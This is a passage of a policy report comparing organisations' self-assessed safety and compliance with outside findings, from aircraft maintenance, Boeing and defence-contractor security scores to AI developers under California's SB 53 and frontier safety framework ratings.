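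Engineers show the same reluctance to report incidents officially. Among the incidents they described in the Australian survey, they or others had officially reported 88% of those that damaged an aircraft and 50% of less serious ones, such as an error that someone caught and corrected. An organisation that counts its official reports would therefore miss many of the warnings that less serious incidents provide. The ATSB recommended that employers set out in advance what would happen to staff who reported their own errors.

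Safety from punishment can't be the whole explanation, though. The German researchers could not match answers to individuals either, and their respondents still overestimated themselves by a wide margin. The questions also differed. Clinicians had to put a percentage on all their work, which few people can do accurately, while technicians only had to remember the job they had just finished, or whether they had done a particular thing in the past year. Someone who believes they nearly always follow the rules may still remember an exception.

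Technicians may also have understated their departures from procedure. Neither survey included observation of the tasks that respondents described, and few studies of aircraft maintenance have compared observation with self-reports of the same work. Observation alone suggests that departures are common. Observers of normal maintenance work at a British facility recorded errors, mostly failures to follow procedure, in 86% of observations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mining Maintenance Data*. Most of the errors were inconsequential, but 34% of observations included errors with an undesired result, such as an area of the aircraft that nobody had checked for damage.

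The European technicians' 34% can't be directly compared with that 86%, because the workplaces differed and the definitions may have too. A proper comparison would need an observer's notes, the technician's own account and the signed card for the same task.

### Southwest Airlines' missed crack inspections

Airlines also attest to the compliance of their whole fleet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issues airworthiness directives, which are orders to deal with a known danger. One directive required airlines to inspect older Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. The danger had been clear since 1988, when a 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight and one person died.

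In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, and it told the FAA the next day. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector for the airline did not insist on it. The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure under a programme that spares airlines a penalty if they report their own violations and fix the cause.

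Southwest made the disclosure and stated that it was in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it was still flying some of them. In the eight days after it first told the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several passed repeatedly through airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest later inspected the 46 aircraft, it found cracks in five.

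Southwest had disclosed the violation accurately but falsely claimed to have corrected it. The FAA accepted the disclosure without making sure that the airline had a lasting solution, although the programme required one. Southwest had committed eight violations of four directives since December 2006, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. FAA inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999, even though one of them had raised concerns about it as early as 2003. The Southwest manager in charge of disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same principal inspector and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

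The FAA defended voluntary disclosure as a way to learn about problems it might not otherwise discover. The Southwest case partly supports this, since the airline itself found the missed inspections, but disclosure worked badly as a substitute for checking the aircraft.

It is harder to say how typical Southwest was. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reports that an FAA audit of US airlines after the case found 99% compliance with airworthiness directives, although four airlines remained under investigation. The FAA had spot-checked maintenance records, which can show that an inspection is overdue, as they did at three of the four airlines, but not that a technician skipped part of an inspection and signed for all of it.

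The inspector general also told Congress that the FAA had missed inspections at seven other major airlines, as reported in the Associated Press' *Investigator* (2009). AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes a later Transportation Department finding that Southwest had failed to properly certify 88 Boeing 737s it had bought abroad, and that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office overseeing the airline between 2018 and 2020.

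### Undocumented work at Boeing

Two further cases come from aircraft manufacturing, which, like maintenance, depends on written instructions, records and sign-offs. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people received minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upward were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

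The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to a repair during production. Boeing staff had removed the bolts and opened the plug so that workers could reach some rivets beside it. Boeing required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed an installation it had already accepted. That record would have specified the work and quality inspections needed to restore the installation, but nobody created one. Someone then closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. Good Morning America reported that the investigators could not identify who had failed to put the bolts back.

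Because there was no removal record, the inspection that might have caught the missing bolts did not take place. An auditor who read only the removal records would have found nothing wrong with this job, just as an auditor who relies on a nursing home's own assessments can miss a fall that the home never recorded. The investigators had other evidence, including a Boeing photograph of the closed plug without its hardware.

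Boeing and the FAA had known for years that staff were not following the removal procedure properly. The NTSB found a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years before the accident. The instructions were hard to use and the training was insufficient. Boeing's corrections, which the FAA had accepted, did not work. The FAA's audit planning and record systems were also too poor to show that the problem kept recurring.

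Three days after the accident, the FAA began a special audit of 737 production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) gives only the general areas of alleged non-compliance: manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that the FAA alleged 97 instances of non-compliance at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, and recorded 23 examples of employees who failed to follow processes or lacked proficiency. Some installation plans did not specify a tool for a step that needed one, and workers sometimes improvised.

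The special audit was much more intensive than usual. About 35 FAA staff spent six weeks on it, and Boeing had about 48 hours' notice. The 737 factory already underwent at least 18 audits a year, typically with one to two weeks' notice. Either the short notice or the size of the team could explain the long list of findings. The routine audits had also found problems, and a retired FAA manager told the NTSB that an inspector could walk into any Boeing facility and find something wrong. The count of 97 has no denominator, so it can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

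Boeing allowed staff to inspect the quality of their own work in parts of its fabrication and sub-assembly operations around Seattle and in Salt Lake City. The FAA acknowledged to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

As in the maintenance surveys, Boeing's staff were fairly open when asked. In May 2024 the company surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing employees, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Boeing gave the results to the FAA along with its improvement plan. The public saw them only when the subcommittee released them that September.

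## Corporate security: self-scores compared with outside assessments

Computers record much of what their users do, so researchers can check people's answers about security against logs. Companies answer similar questions about their own security for customers and insurers. US defence contractors are especially useful to study because they score their own security on the same scale that an outside assessor would use.

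### What people say and what their computers record

Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017), in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, collected data on the behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and surveyed them about their security habits. The answers correlated with the measured behaviour for only a fairly small number of habits, mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action from the user. Participants did not accurately report several other important behaviours. People rarely use a computer for the sake of security, and the researchers concluded that they don't notice some of these behaviours enough to report them. *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021) summarises the finding as people reporting their actions more accurately than their awareness. By that reasoning, people should answer more accurately about typing in a password than about staying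 alert to fake websites.

These correlations measure how well the answers rank people, not the size of the gap. If every answer were off by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, as with the nursing homes' fall rates. With a correlation of zero, a manager who used the answers to choose staff for training would do no better than choosing at random.

Self-reports about passwords can point to the wrong risk. In earlier studies, people tended to say they reused their weaker passwords. Wash, Rader and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Password Choices*, logged the passwords that 134 people, mostly students, entered in their web browsers over about six weeks. The participants mainly reused their more complex passwords, especially ones they had to enter often, such as their university password. The researchers suspect that typing a strong password every day helps people remember it,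 making it convenient to use elsewhere. Participants' stated intentions matched their actual passwords only weakly. An employer who believed the earlier self-reports would expect staff not to reuse a strong work password elsewhere, but it may be the one they reuse most.

Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared how soon people say they would install software updates with how soon computer owners installed them. They showed each of 2,092 people one real update message, for a program such as Firefox or Adobe Flash, and asked how quickly they would respond. They also had installation records for the same updates from 517,932 home computers. Respondents usually said they would tell a friend to update immediately. They said they would update within a week themselves, but most of the computers took a few weeks.

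That comparison used two different groups of people, and the update messages dated from 2009 to 2012, several years before the study appeared. The researchers also counted only computers that eventually installed the update. This left out owners who never did, so actual practice was probably worse than the records suggest. Redmiles and colleagues still see some value in surveys, because most answers differed from the records in a consistent direction that researchers could correct for. Answers about details that respondents had to read carefully, such as whether an update required a restart, could not be corrected this way.

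People with technical knowledge have the same problem. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) tested people working in IT on certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. Fifty-five participants said their trust in an expired certificate depended on how long ago it had expired, but only 36 of them (65%) had inspected the certificate. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) describes an experiment on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Participants' ratings of their own security intentions and internet skill were unrelated to whether they turned on two-factor authentication.

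People with the worst security habits may also give the most reassuring answers about them. *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) compared questionnaire answers with data from participants' phones, their network traffic and a series of test challenges. Participants with low security awareness reported safer behaviour than the more aware ones, and answered more firmly. The German physicians similarly did not lower their estimates for the moments when they disinfected their hands least. If companies behave like these smartphone users, a customer should not take a confident self-assessment as a sign of good security, but one study of individuals is weak evidence about companies.

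Better questionnaires predict security behaviour somewhat more accurately. In *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*, Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024) reduced 374 pieces of security advice to 20 questions that cover more habits than the usual questionnaire. They used browser data from 672 people to check three behaviours: clearing the browsing history, keeping different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and updating the operating system. The new questionnaire predicted all three better than the older one, by 6% to 9% on a standard measure of accuracy.

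Most of these participants were students or ordinary computer users answering a researcher's questions. A company that scores its own security for a customer could also lose a contract over a low score.

### How US defence contractors score themselves

Many contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", government information that is not secret but still needs protection. Their contracts require them to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 110 requirements cover areas such as who can log in, how the company fixes weaknesses in its network, and what it does after an attack. Contractors had to implement the standard by the end of 2017, and since 30 November 2020 they have also had to post a score in a Defense Department database.

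A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet. Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, apply the same method to self-assessments and to the outside certification some contracts now require. The table takes the number of requirements at each weight from SSE, which sells services to contractors, and the description of the one-point group from Ancitus, a compliance guide.

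| Points lost for each unmet requirement | Number of requirements | Possible effect of not meeting one | Most points a contractor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Significant exploitation of the network or theft of defence information | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | A specific and confined effect on security | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 |

The remaining requirement is a system security plan, which describes the company's systems and how it protects them. It carries no points, but nobody can complete an assessment without it. A contractor that met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points and score 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible score.

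If a contractor fails *a* five-point requirements, *b* three-point requirements and *c* one-point requirements, then

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c.

Take an invented contractor that believes it fails two five-point requirements, one three-point requirement and two one-point requirements. It reports 110 − 10 − 3 − 2 = 95. An outside assessor agrees about those five, but finds that the company also fails four more five-point requirements and three more three-point ones. The assessor's score is

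110 − (5 × 6) − (3 × 4) − 2 = 66,

which is 29 points lower.

The contractor claimed to meet 105 of the 110 requirements (95.5%), and the assessor found that it met 98 (89.1%), a gap of 6.4 percentage points. Their scores differ by 29 points because most of the disputed requirements carry five points each. This weighting also means that a company can meet most of the requirements and still have a negative score. A contractor that failed 30 five-point requirements and met the other 80 would comply with 73% of the standard and score −40.

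The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a contractor to state who did the assessment, when, and against which version of the standard, and to give a total score, such as 95 out of 110. The total alone doesn't show the Defense Department which requirements the company counted as met. RSI Security's *NIST 800-171 Assessment Methodology Overview* explains that the department gives a contractor's own score a confidence level of "low". For a "medium" assessment, department staff review the company's descriptions of its security plan.

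### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the US Army and Air Force. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company describes how its security score changed.

| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP submits its own score | 104 |
| 27 July 2022 | A consultant it has hired reports a different score to the company | −142 |
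| 19 January 2023 | A whistleblower sues MORSECORP on the government's behalf | |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about its cybersecurity | |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP submits a new score, from a third party | 57 |
| October 2023 | It submits another third-party score | 82 |
| May 2024 | It submits another third-party score | 110 |

The consultant's score was 246 points below the company's own, on a scale spanning 313 points. The consultant also told MORSECORP that it had implemented about 22% of the requirements. The company's self-score of 104 was six points below the maximum, which allows for at most six failed requirements, so MORSECORP was in effect claiming to meet at least 94.5% of them. The gap is therefore at least 72 percentage points, wider than the 62 points by which German surgeons overestimated their hand hygiene before aseptic tasks.

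Exaggeration may not explain all of that difference. Eighteen months passed between the two scores, and the company's systems could have changed. MORSECORP had also partly implemented some of the remaining 78% of requirements. But other facts in the agreement make 104 hard to defend. MORSECORP admitted that between January 2018 and February 2023 it had not fully implemented requirements whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network. Requirements that fit this description are worth five points each, so failing just two would have lowered the score to 100. The company also lacked a consolidated written plan for each of its systems until the day it submitted the score, so it can't have had long to compare its practice with one.

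The company also used an outside firm to host its email from January 2018 to September 2022 without making sure the firm met the government's security requirements for cloud services.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Defense Department's database for more than ten months after the consultant's report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* notes that the company corrected the score three months after the subpoena. The government alleged that MORSECORP had claimed payment while knowing that it didn't meet its contracts' security requirements. The company admitted the facts about its scores and systems, but those facts do not establish whether anyone there knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. The original score could have been an honest mistake, but that would not explain the decision to leave it unchanged after July 2022,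 when the company had good reason to know it was wrong.

MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest, half of it as restitution. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the whistleblower was the company's head of security and received a share under a law that rewards whistleblower suits. The case began with this insider, although the Defense Department had a score on file for the whole period.

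The US attorney for Massachusetts, Leah Foley, said that enforcement also protects contractors who follow the rules from a competitive disadvantage. If customers accept scores without checking them, a company that honestly posts 57 may lose work to a rival that posts an untested 104.

### What auditors found at other contractors

A company that the government has pursued for fraud is unlikely to be typical, but the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General has audited contractors that were not chosen because of a lawsuit. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense had requested, the office selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine of the 26 had contracts that the auditors could evaluate, according to a summary by the defence industry association NDIA, *DoD OIG Releases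 Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019).

The auditors found several common lapses among the nine contractors. JD Supra's *Vulnerable Systems* reports that contractors did not consistently use strong passwords or multi-factor authentication (which requires more than a password), track threats, or deal with weaknesses in their networks. Their agreements with the government already required these basic precautions.

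The audit also found that the contractors' customers, the military services and defence agencies, had no process for verifying whether contractors were using the required protections, Inside Defense reported. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents to the department between March 2015 and June 2018, and NDIA says that these reports prompted the audit.

In the 2019 audit, auditors examined a small group of contractors and found lapses in meeting requirements that had been in their contracts for years. The audit does not establish the typical gap between self-scores and outside scores. The auditors did not choose the 26 contractors at random, so the results at nine of them do not give a failure rate for all 12,075. Contractors also did not yet have to post scores.

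In an audit published in 2022, the DoD Office of Inspector General pointed out that the scoring rule introduced in November 2020 did not apply to existing contracts, including all the ones it had reviewed. The problems it had found could therefore remain undetected. The office recommended that officials use their existing authority to assess contractors under those older contracts too. An average score calculated from the database at that time would have left out companies that had no duty to post one.

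The DoD Office of Inspector General later collected its findings in *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). JD Supra reports that the office carried out five audits on the subject between 2018 and 2023 and had supported five Justice Department fraud investigations since 2022. The inspector general suggested that contractors look for the same weaknesses in their own systems before attesting to compliance.

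Because some of the evidence comes from fraud investigations, the list shows which problems recur but not how many contractors have them. To find a typical gap, assessors would need to choose contractors at random, score their systems without relying on the companies' conclusions, and subtract each result from the score in the database on the same date. The calculation would be easy because both scores use the same scale, but the assessments would be expensive.

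### A disputed answer on an insurance form

Insurers also rely on what companies say about their own security. In *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to declare a cyber-insurance policy void from the start. When International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, applied for the policy, its chief executive signed an attestation that the company used multi-factor authentication.

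In May 2022, attackers hit the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not for its servers or the other systems covered by the attestation. Travelers sued that July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known. In August, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for the attack.

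According to Travelers, the company's false answer was about where it used multi-factor authentication. The company did have some, so it could truthfully have answered yes to a vague question about whether it used any. The attestation was more specific about where the protection had to apply, so the insurer could check the answer.

No court tested that account, because the parties settled, and Travelers had a financial interest in finding the answer false. Travelers also checked only after the attack. Inspecting every applicant costs an insurer money and may lose it customers to less demanding competitors, whereas a single investigation after a claim can save it the whole payout. If insurers generally wait until a claim to check, a company that gives the same wrong answer and is never attacked can keep renewing its policy without anyone finding out.

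## What widens the gap, and what that predicts for AI developers

Investigators seldom establish why an organisation has described itself too favourably, and they did not establish it for the nursing homes' unreported falls or MORSECORP's first security score. Several causes can produce such errors, most of them without any intent to deceive.

### Why self-assessments run high

People who want to look good adjust their answers to whoever will read them. Aircraft technicians told researchers about shortcuts they had left off the records their employers would see. Companies face the same temptation with customers and investors. Johnston, writing about companies' environmental, health and safety performance, argues that if every company gains by hiding bad news and exaggerating good news, their statements will not give markets the information they need. Johnston adds that private certification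 doesn't automatically solve this, because something has to make the certifier credible too.

Overconfident people believe their own inflated answers, so the threat of a fine for lying has little effect on them. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work, although at most half of any group can be better than its median member.

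Vague questions let people answer sincerely and still disagree. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a father who thought good drivers were cautious and a grandson who thought they had quick reactions. Each would have rated himself the better driver. The term "sufficient safeguards" is at least as open to interpretation as "good driver". Clear definitions make self-ratings like the drivers' substantially more accurate, but they do not remove the gap. Asking the German physicians about specific moments for hand hygiene hardly narrowed theirs.

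The person who signs an assessment often hasn't seen the work. The chief executive of International Control Services attested to login protections that, according to its insurer, most of the company's systems didn't have. Reports of faults can also fail to reach the signatory. If each report has to go through three people, and each of them passes on four out of five, the signatory hears of only about half the faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Staff have less reason to hold back good news, so the signatory's picture is too favourable even if nobody lies.

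Some organisations adopt a written policy and change little else. Boeing's staff, for example, failed for years to follow its removal procedure properly. King and Lenox discuss this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* as symbolic adoption, in which a company adopts the outward form of a standard without making the necessary changes. They allow that it may come from naivety as well as deliberate deception.

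Finally, an organisation that chooses its own standard may choose one on which it scores well. Dunning and colleagues report that people tend to overrate themselves when they have wide latitude in defining competence. A team that has spent two years building filters may sincerely regard filters as the most important part of safety. A company may also relax a threshold because its product is about to cross it. An outsider who sees only the new threshold can't easily tell whether the choice was sincere or calculated.

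### When overstating pays

Overstatement can also be a business decision. Let B be what an organisation gains by overstating its safety, p the chance that someone catches it, and L what it then loses. Its expected loss is p × L, so overstating pays when

B > p × L.

An organisation that would gain $2 million and lose $10 million if caught comes out ahead on average if the chance of detection is below 20% (2 / 10). The formula assumes that it keeps the $2 million even if caught. If it would have to repay the money, L should include that amount.

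The same condition applies to a decision not to look for problems. A company that skips an expensive check saves money and also lowers p, because it creates no record of a problem for anyone to find.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts a figure on part of L. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million per violation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025).

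That maximum is small for a leading developer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $7.7 million an hour, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but its adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. At that margin, it takes about 52 minutes to make $1 million in adjusted profit.

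Suppose a developer of this size overstates a safeguard so that it can release a model, and the release raises revenue by 1% for a single day. If revenue counts as the gain, B is $1.85 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million could not alone deter the overstatement even if detection were certain. If only profit counts, at a 15% margin, the increase would have to last four days for the gain to exceed the fine. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Under the original maximum, a chance of detection above 18.5% (1.85 / 10) would have made the expected fine larger than the one-day revenue gain.

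The penalty section has no rule for counting a lapse that lasts for months. Even if a court treated each day of a 100-day lapse as a separate violation, the maximum would be $100 million, or about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

For a fine, p is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a penalty follows. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it does not punish reasonable overconfidence. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

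The fine is only one part of what a developer could lose:

L = fine + lost business + legal liability.

In the example above, if the chance of detection is 10%, L must exceed $18.5 million for honesty to pay. The fine accounts for at most $1 million of that. The other $17.5 million is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, so losing a few large customers might make up the difference. Anthropic evidently takes these costs seriously. Its share-offering prospectus warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warns of liabilities that insurance may not cover (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

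Concern for their reputation deters developers from overstating their safety only if customers find out and care. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in its biological weapons filter in August 2026, and its revenue that quarter was 47% higher than in the quarter before. Growth had slowed from about 144% in the spring, but Anthropic's explanations for this include price cuts, and nothing in Nolan's account connects the slowdown with the filter. Customers might react more harshly to a lapse that a developer had hidden.

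Research on companies in another setting supports the general form of the condition. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China that were certified to international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply in practice based on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected and their own capabilities.

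### Promises to self-police in the chemical industry and elsewhere

For much of the 1990s, the US chemical industry relied on signed self-assessments under a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after public opinion turned against chemical companies. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

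The codes told companies what to do without setting the results they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left each company to decide how much. Once a year, every member assessed its own progress and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

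King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions data that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size, industry branch and the year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

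Companies with higher emissions than similar companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main statistical models they improved more slowly relative to their part of the industry. The slower improvement is less certain, because the effect of membership was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for all the fixed differences between companies. This stricter model can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period, so its result is weak evidence for or against an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made its members improve faster.

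The study also measured pollution, not the truth of the signed assessments, so it gives no gap in percentage points. Its emissions figures came from the companies' own reports to the government, and if members counted their emissions more carefully than non-members, the comparison would have made members look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The cuts sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members, possibly because the programme shifted public pressure from members to non-members.

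King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plant operators police one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. It oversaw fewer companies than Responsible Care did, those companies competed less with one another, and the federal nuclear regulator could inspect a plant and shut it down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can find out what each company does.

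The chemical industry replied to the research by saying it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King cites a report in which the federal government credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, the industry's programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

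In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when organisations keep a promise to regulate themselves. Among the US industrial facilities in their sample, those under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through, as were those that had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

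Their result complicates the incentive condition. Surveillance raises p, and it helped, as the condition predicts. But a company that promises to regulate itself to escape a penalty may not change its practice. SB 53 may create a similar problem. It penalises developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### Four predictions that could fail

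These causes suggest four patterns in the evidence on AI developers. Each could turn out to be wrong.

When outsiders can check a developer's safety verdict and find it wrong, the verdict should usually have overstated the developer's safety. The prediction fails if overly cautious mistakes, such as treating a harmless model as dangerous, are about as common. Testing it requires only the direction of each error. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance that at least nine of ten independent errors were overstatements would be about 1% (11/1,024).

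However, the public record is not a fair sample of errors. Critics look harder for overstatements than for understatements. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Some unfavourable findings may therefore never appear.

**Gaps are larger for continuous operations than for one-off published acts.** Anyone can see whether a developer has published a system card. A claim that a filter covers all traffic has to stay true every day, through every change of software, and few people can check it. Suppose the chance that nothing disables a safeguard is 99.9% on any given day. The chance that it runs unbroken for a year is then

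0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69,

so there is a 31% chance of at least one lapse. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The prediction fails if developers neglect their publishing commitments as often as their safeguards lapse.

**Gaps are larger where the developer wrote the criterion.** When a developer and an outsider apply the same criterion, they should disagree more often if the developer wrote it and has to interpret a phrase such as "meaningful assistance" than if someone else fixed the requirement in advance. This prediction is wrong if outsiders overturn the developer's verdicts equally often in both cases. It doesn't cover easy tests that developers set for themselves, since a developer may pass such a test honestly and leave no gap by that test.

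**Gaps are smaller where staff can speak safely.** People close to the work know about faults that the person signing the self-assessment never hears about. MORSECORP's head of security brought the case against it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports it receives with officers and directors every quarter. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law. Amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' concerns that the late changes weakened the safeguards they had sought.

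The way to test this prediction is to compare what a company publishes with what outsiders then find. The prediction fails if outsiders find as many undisclosed lapses at companies with well-protected staff as at other companies. A count of admitted lapses can't test it, because staff who feel safe will report more of them.

### Why no percentage carries over

The gaps measured in other fields range from two percentage points to at least 72. Their average would depend mainly on which tasks researchers chose to study and which companies the government chose to pursue. It would make no sense to subtract the 27-point median for clinical guidelines from a developer's claim that its filter stops 99% of attacks.

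Software also fails differently from people. A nurse sometimes forgets to disinfect, so her compliance falls between none and all. A filter screens every request it receives until a wrong setting switches it off, and then it screens none, possibly for months. Other fields can therefore suggest the direction of developers' errors and where to look for them, but not how large they are.

### The case for the developers' own judgement

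Developers hold much of the relevant expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 partly on this ground. AI changes so fast that writing detailed rules too early may entrench ineffective ones, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law therefore lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about how well these work. Outside bodies also lose experts to developers. Since working on the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

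An outsider who knows less than the developer may be wrong, so a disagreement between them doesn't always show a gap between the developer's self-assessment and its practice. But developers' expertise is a better reason to let them design safeguards than to let them certify the results. Ziosi describes an approach in which public bodies verify companies' claims.

It is also hard to say that a developer has fallen short where no standard exists. A hospital can compare its practice with rules the World Health Organization set years ago, but AI developers have had to invent most of theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe as nascent even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors, and they acknowledge that many developers invest substantially in safety and security. A company may write its own threshold because nobody else has written one, rather than to make the test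 easier.

Some developers also publish unfavourable findings about themselves. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. These warnings are weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's account of its disabled filter, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose such risks, and warned investors have less to complain about later. In the filter account, the company named a specific failure and lowered its rating of its own safety. If expertise and candour of that kind outweigh the incentives, outsiders who examine developers' verdicts should find few errors, with some verdicts too favourable and others too harsh.

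## What outsiders find from public evidence about AI developers

People with no access to a developer's systems can still assess what it promises in its safety framework, what it discloses about keeping those promises, and some of what it does. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, since a developer could promise little and work carefully, or publish a detailed framework and ignore it. Comparing a developer's self-assessment with its practice requires evidence of what it does, which is the hardest of the three to see from outside.

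### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, the reasoning behind it and the passages it relied on for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

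A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%. This "peer ceiling" is three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and security | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 47% | 16% | 31 |
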